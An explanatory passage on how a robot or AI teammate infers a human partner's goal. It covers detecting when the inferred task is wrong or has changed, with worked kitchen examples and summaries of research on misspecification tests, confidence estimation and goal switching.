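The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 points with a signaller and loses 0.4 with anyone else, so it is the better choice only if more than half of the strangers it meets are signalling. If the wide shape were right only 10% of the time, more than 78% of them would have to be signalling. People most need to signal unlikely goals, but these are also the goals a robot is most likely to infer wrongly from an action that meant nothing.

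Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that pragmatic robots depend more on correct assumptions about the person. They reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even when its model of them is wrong. The example partly supports this reply. A person can get either shape with the pragmatic robot, which was impossible with the literal one. But someone who wants the tall shape has to know to start on top, and a stranger who doesn't will get the wrong shape half the time.

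A newcomer can also assign a probability to whether its teammate is signalling, rather than deciding in advance. If it thinks half of all strangers signal, a block at the side should leave it 50% sure of the wide shape, not 100%. If it thinks 80% do, it should be 71% sure. When it is 50% sure of the shape, either move in response earns 1 point on average, while knowing the goal would earn 2. If the newcomer can talk, a question is most useful at this point.

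## Noticing that the inferred task is wrong or has changed

Return to the cook who is making curry while the newcomer's list contains only soup and salad. Besides the onions and the lettuce, the cook can now go to a spice rack, which is worth 2 points for either listed dish. With the earlier values for the vegetables and β at 1, the newcomer expects these choices:

| | Onions | Lettuce | Spices |
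|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Salad | 26% | 71% | 4% |

The cook makes six trips, alternating between the onions and the spices. The trips to the onions are evidence for soup, while the trips to the spices are about equally unlikely for both dishes, so they barely affect the comparison. The newcomer ends up 98% sure that the dish is soup.

The warning sign disappears in the last step of Bayes' rule, when the newcomer rescales its beliefs to add up to 100%. Before that, they add up to the overall probability of the cook's actions under the listed tasks, which is tiny here. But this total shrinks with every action even when the right task is on the list, so the newcomer also needs to know what would be normal. Someone making soup would visit the spice rack three or more times in six trips only about 0.1% of the time.

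### Comparing the cook with simulated cooks

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turned this kind of check into a general test. They point out that a belief measures how likely each model is relative to the others on the list, not whether any of them is correct. Their test takes a single model, such as "making soup, with β at 1", or the average of all the listed models weighted by the current belief. It has four steps:

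1. For every action the teammate takes, draw one at random from the model's prediction for the same situation. This produces a simulated sequence to compare with the real one.
2. Score both sequences on how well they fit the model, and average the difference over the interaction so far.
3. Simulate more sequences, typically 50, and compare each with the first simulated one in the same way. These differences indicate what to expect if the model is right.
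4. Fit a curve to those differences. Reject the model if the real teammate's difference falls where the curve is below 1% of its peak height.

One of their scores divides the probability of each action by the probability of the most likely action. Under the soup model, a trip to the onions scores 1 and a trip to the spices scores 0.05. The curry cook's six trips average 0.52, while a soup cook's would average about 0.86.

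Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the height ratio an approximate p-value. On a bell-shaped curve, a correct model would produce a result with a ratio of 1% or lower only about 0.24% of the time, so the test rejects less often than its 1% level suggests.

In 1,000 simulated interactions, each agent chose its actions from randomly generated probabilities. The test received the correct model half the time and a different random one otherwise. With most scores, the test was right at close to 100% of time steps, whether agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. But with a score based only on how often each action occurred overall, it failed to reject wrong models, because all these agents use every action about equally often in the long run.

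Those interactions lasted 10,000 steps, though, and the accuracy is an average over all those steps, so a test that took 100 steps to reject a wrong model could still score 99%. A newcomer in a kitchen may see only ten actions before it needs to help.

The test also did less well with agents that adapt to the other player. It still usually accepted correct models, but its results with wrong ones were mixed. Some of these agents followed decision trees that branched on the other player's moves. A player that never makes the moves leading to a branch can't discover that its model of that branch is wrong. Accuracy improved considerably when the player acted at random, which explored more of the tree. Similarly, a newcomer that always heats the stock can't discover that it is wrong about how an adaptable cook would respond to other actions.

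*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) defines an extreme version, in which a wrong list causes an agent to cycle through the same situations forever. The agent believes its actions will complete the task, but the task requires different ones.

If the test keeps rejecting a model, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest building a new one or falling back on a default plan such as maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case. In the earlier payoff table, that means laying out bowls. But maximin requires known payoffs, and a newcomer that has rejected every task on its list no longer knows them. Building a new model is more promising if the newcomer has a way to generate one. For example, the household helper that Puig and colleagues built generates new goals after the person's actions have contradicted all the old ones.

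### Doubting the model as well as the task

The newcomer can also include the doubt in its belief by inferring β along with the task. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains a person, instead of how rational the person is. If every listed task explains the person's actions badly, low values of β become more likely for all of them. The update is the usual one, applied to pairs:

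b_new(τ, β) ∝ P(a | τ, β) × b_old(τ, β)

Suppose the newcomer considers two values of β, 1 and 0.1, and starts with a probability of 25% on each combination of dish and β. The table shows its beliefs as the curry cook alternates between onions and spices.

| Trips so far | Soup, if β is fixed at 1 | Soup, if β is inferred | β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 59% | 82% |
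| 4 | 94% | 60% | 94% |
| 6 | 98% | 63% | 98% |

With β at 0.1, the cook's choices are nearly random, so they provide little evidence about the dish. The newcomer still doesn't know about the curry, but it is now only 63% sure of soup. Under the earlier payoff table, that is low enough for it to lay out bowls.

A clumsy cook who was making soup could have made the same six trips and left the newcomer with the same beliefs. More trips can separate the two explanations, because a clumsy cook should make varied mistakes. With β at 0.1, a soup cook would go to the lettuce about a third of the time, so the chance of avoiding it for 20 trips is less than 0.1%. If the cook never touches the lettuce, a simulation test would eventually reject clumsiness too. The newcomer could also use a more specific model of clumsiness, like the one from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which infers goals even from plans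 that fail or backtrack.

### Robots that lower their confidence

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past without a collision. They compared a robot that inferred β with robots that fixed it at 0.05 or 10. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β kept farther away from them than the other two and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, the robot that inferred β was no safer than the other two but several seconds faster.

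The two fixed values were deliberately extreme, so a sensible value between them might have narrowed the gap. The robot also only had to stay out of the way, which is easier than choosing how to help.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues applied the idea to inferring what a person wants a robot to do. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee to a table. The robot's model included three things they might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop.

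The robot became highly confident in the right objective in 10 of the 12 demonstrations where people avoided the laptop. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, an objective that wasn't on the robot's list, its belief spread almost evenly over all the listed objectives, and β was at its lowest values.

Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently but mistakenly inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup near the table. The robot's formula rewarded pushing the cup straight down and sliding it along, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit even though the right objective was on the robot's list. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify it.

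Bobu and colleagues suggest that a collaborating robot stop and ask when the most likely β for every objective is below a threshold. The threshold needs to be calibrated on a few examples.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

To handle physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm while it is moving, Bobu and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable for whether any listed objective explains the push. The robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. A much larger push than necessary suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot learns from the push in proportion to the probability that a listed objective explains it.

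Twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's list of features lacked the one they were correcting, a method that ignored confusing pushes ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than one that learned from every push. When the list included that feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. People also noticed less unwanted learning with the first method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a confusing push still doesn't know what the person meant by it.

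In the kitchen, suppose the newcomer initially assigns 45% probability to soup, 45% to salad and 10% to "none of these". It has to make an assumption about how a cook with an unlisted task would behave. If it assumes such a cook goes to each of the three destinations with probability one third, the six trips raise its belief in "none of these" to 87%. That assumption is equivalent to adding a cook with β at zero, so the newcomer can't distinguish a missing task from random behavior this way either.

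The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the kitchen had 17 more destinations that neither listed dish needs, and the newcomer spread the probability evenly over all 20, each would get 5%. After the same six trips, the newcomer's belief in "none of these" would be below 0.01%.

The assumed likelihood also affects the rate of false alarms. Suppose the newcomer raises an alarm when its belief in "none of these" passes 50%, and the cook's first trip is to the spices.

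| Assumed chance of spices under an unlisted task | Belief in "none of these" after one trip | First-trip false alarms if the dish is soup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0% |
| 33% | 49% | 0% |
| 80% | 70% | 4% |

Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a false alarm over a longer period. If the soup model is exactly right, the chance that the belief in "none of these" ever passes 50% is at most 10 ÷ 45, or 22%. Waiting for 90% reduces this limit to about 2.5%, but a task that really is missing then takes longer to detect.

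Bobu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their robot. They modeled unexplained pushes as random noise around the planned movement. If the assumed noise is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the robot never detects that its list is incomplete. Extremely wide noise spreads its probability too thinly to explain any particular push, and extremely narrow noise predicts almost no change. They set the width using recorded pushes and had no automatic way to do it.

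### When the task changes

So far, the cook has had one task throughout. If the cook switches from soup to salad, the newcomer's earlier evidence was correct but is now out of date. In the two-option kitchen with β at 1, the odds of soup are about 140,000 to 1 after ten trips to the onions, and it then takes seven trips to the lettuce before salad looks more likely.

The newcomer can adapt faster by assuming the cook might switch dishes at any time. Before each update, it moves a little of its belief from each dish to the other. The table shows how the assumed chance of a switch affects the newcomer's adaptation.

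| Chance of a switch per trip | Belief in soup after ten trips to onions | After one trip to lettuce | Trips to lettuce until salad is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 7 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 92% | 3 |
| 5% | 98% | 68% | 2 |
| 20% | 90% | 32% | 1 |

But a cook who is still making soup goes to the lettuce 12% of the time. With a 20% chance of switching, each of those trips would convince the newcomer that the dish had changed. With a 5% chance, the newcomer would still think soup more likely but would stop working on it, because the earlier payoffs justify working on soup only when the newcomer is at least 80% sure of it.

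Mirsky and colleagues describe two other methods in their survey of ad hoc teamwork. One adds up the likelihoods of past actions instead of multiplying them, so a single impossible action can't rule out a task for good. It can be slow, though. In this example, salad would take 11 trips to overtake soup. The other, ConvCPD, turns the history of likelihoods into an image and trains a neural network to detect the change. This helps when a teammate switches to a type of behavior that the agent had nearly or completely ruled out.

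A warning that the inferred task is wrong can also come late. *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026) monitored a program that infers a human operator's goal from movements. In a test with goal switches, the program began all 60 periods with the wrong goal, 42 of them with more than 70% confidence. The monitor's conflict signal stayed low just after each switch, when the program was most wrong, and rose only as evidence for the new goal accumulated.

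How much the speed of detection matters depends on the task. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms sharing a workspace. Partway through, one arm changed its behavior, for example from helping to blocking. Detecting the change reduced later collisions from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode. The best unassisted detector caught 86% of changes within three time steps (150 milliseconds), compared with 58% for a standard statistical change detector and 30% for a Bayesian model of the other agent. All of them caught every change within five steps. Collisions were similar for all the detectors, between 0.99 and 1.29 per episode, so the extra steps made little difference to this measure of safety.

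### A robot that expects people to change their minds

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a cooking robot that explicitly checks for a change of goal. It has 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits, with many possible step sequences for each. The person and the robot take turns.

The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. It adds each new action to every subset. If no subset then fits a recipe, as when someone making a salad picks up chocolate, the robot concludes that the person has switched recipes.

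It then searches the person's whole history for earlier actions that could still be useful. It drops the most specialized actions first, because an action that many recipes share is more likely to suit the new one. Fetching a bowl would therefore usually stay on the list longer than fetching lettuce.

To work out the new recipe, the robot steers the person much as the robot that fetched the kale did. It plans three actions ahead and favors doing the steps that many recipes need, which should leave the person with a differentiating action that only a few of the remaining recipes need. Differentiating actions speed up the inference after a switch, but the robot detects the switch when the observed actions fail to match any recipe.

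Ghose and colleagues compared the robot with three others. Recursive Bayesian allows for changing goals, much like the switching calculation above, but it relies on a short history and waits for the person to do something revealing. The other two actively seek information but assume a fixed goal. One of them is an earlier version of the planner in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, and the 2026 version still assumes the goal is fixed.

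The tests covered all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, three times each. The simulated person either kept to one recipe, switched once without making mistakes, or switched once and made a mistake on 10% of steps. In both switching conditions, the new robot identified the second recipe faster, stopped guessing wrong sooner, and was right more often than the other three. It added few steps to the 28.7 an average session needs. When the person never switched, the new robot and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess about halfway through.

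The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped most, because the robot differs from Recursive Bayesian in both its use of history and its active steering. Mistakes did little harm, which is reassuring because roughly three-quarters of the error-prone people would make at least one in their 14 or so turns, and a mistake can look exactly like a switch. The robot can presumably recover because it searches the whole history again, so it can reconsider actions it had set aside.

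Ghose and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot using the new method detected the switch to a fruit parfait and fetched oatmeal, while Recursive Bayesian had difficulty updating until the final step. This was a demonstration rather than a user study, since the only participant was an informed researcher.

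The method works only if the new recipe is on the list. If a teammate starts cooking a curry that isn't listed, no recipe will match their actions for long, so the robot might infer one switch after another. A newcomer that keeps detecting switches should therefore suspect that its list is missing a task.

### Undoing the wrong help

Once the newcomer changes its mind about the task, some of its earlier work may hinder the new one. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a robot helping a bricklayer when rain forces the crew indoors to put up drywall. The water and buckets it has already brought are still useful for cleaning, but mixing more mortar would be a waste. The newcomer should first stop adding to the old task, which usually does little harm even if that task turns out to be the right one.

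Undoing finished work is a bigger gamble. Suppose the stock is hot and the newcomer now thinks the dish is salad with probability p. Leaving the stock on costs 4 points if the dish is salad, because the cook needs the burner. Taking it off costs 1 point of work, plus 6 to reheat it if the dish is soup after all. Taking it off is better on average when

4p > 1 + 6(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 70%. Turning the heat down might be a better first step if it frees the burner for a while and keeps the stock warm.

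Undoing the work can also produce better evidence. A cook who was going along with soup only to avoid wasting the stock is free to choose again once the stock is gone, so the next trip to the onions or the lettuce is informative. Ghose and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because ingredients in their kitchen never run out and neither partner can put one back.

If the newcomer has no good explanation left, it can hand control back. That is simple when a person is steering, as with Fu and colleagues' robot arm, but when teammates work separately, there may be no controls to hand back. The newcomer can instead ask what to do next, or put down what it is holding somewhere out of the way and let the cook use the stove.
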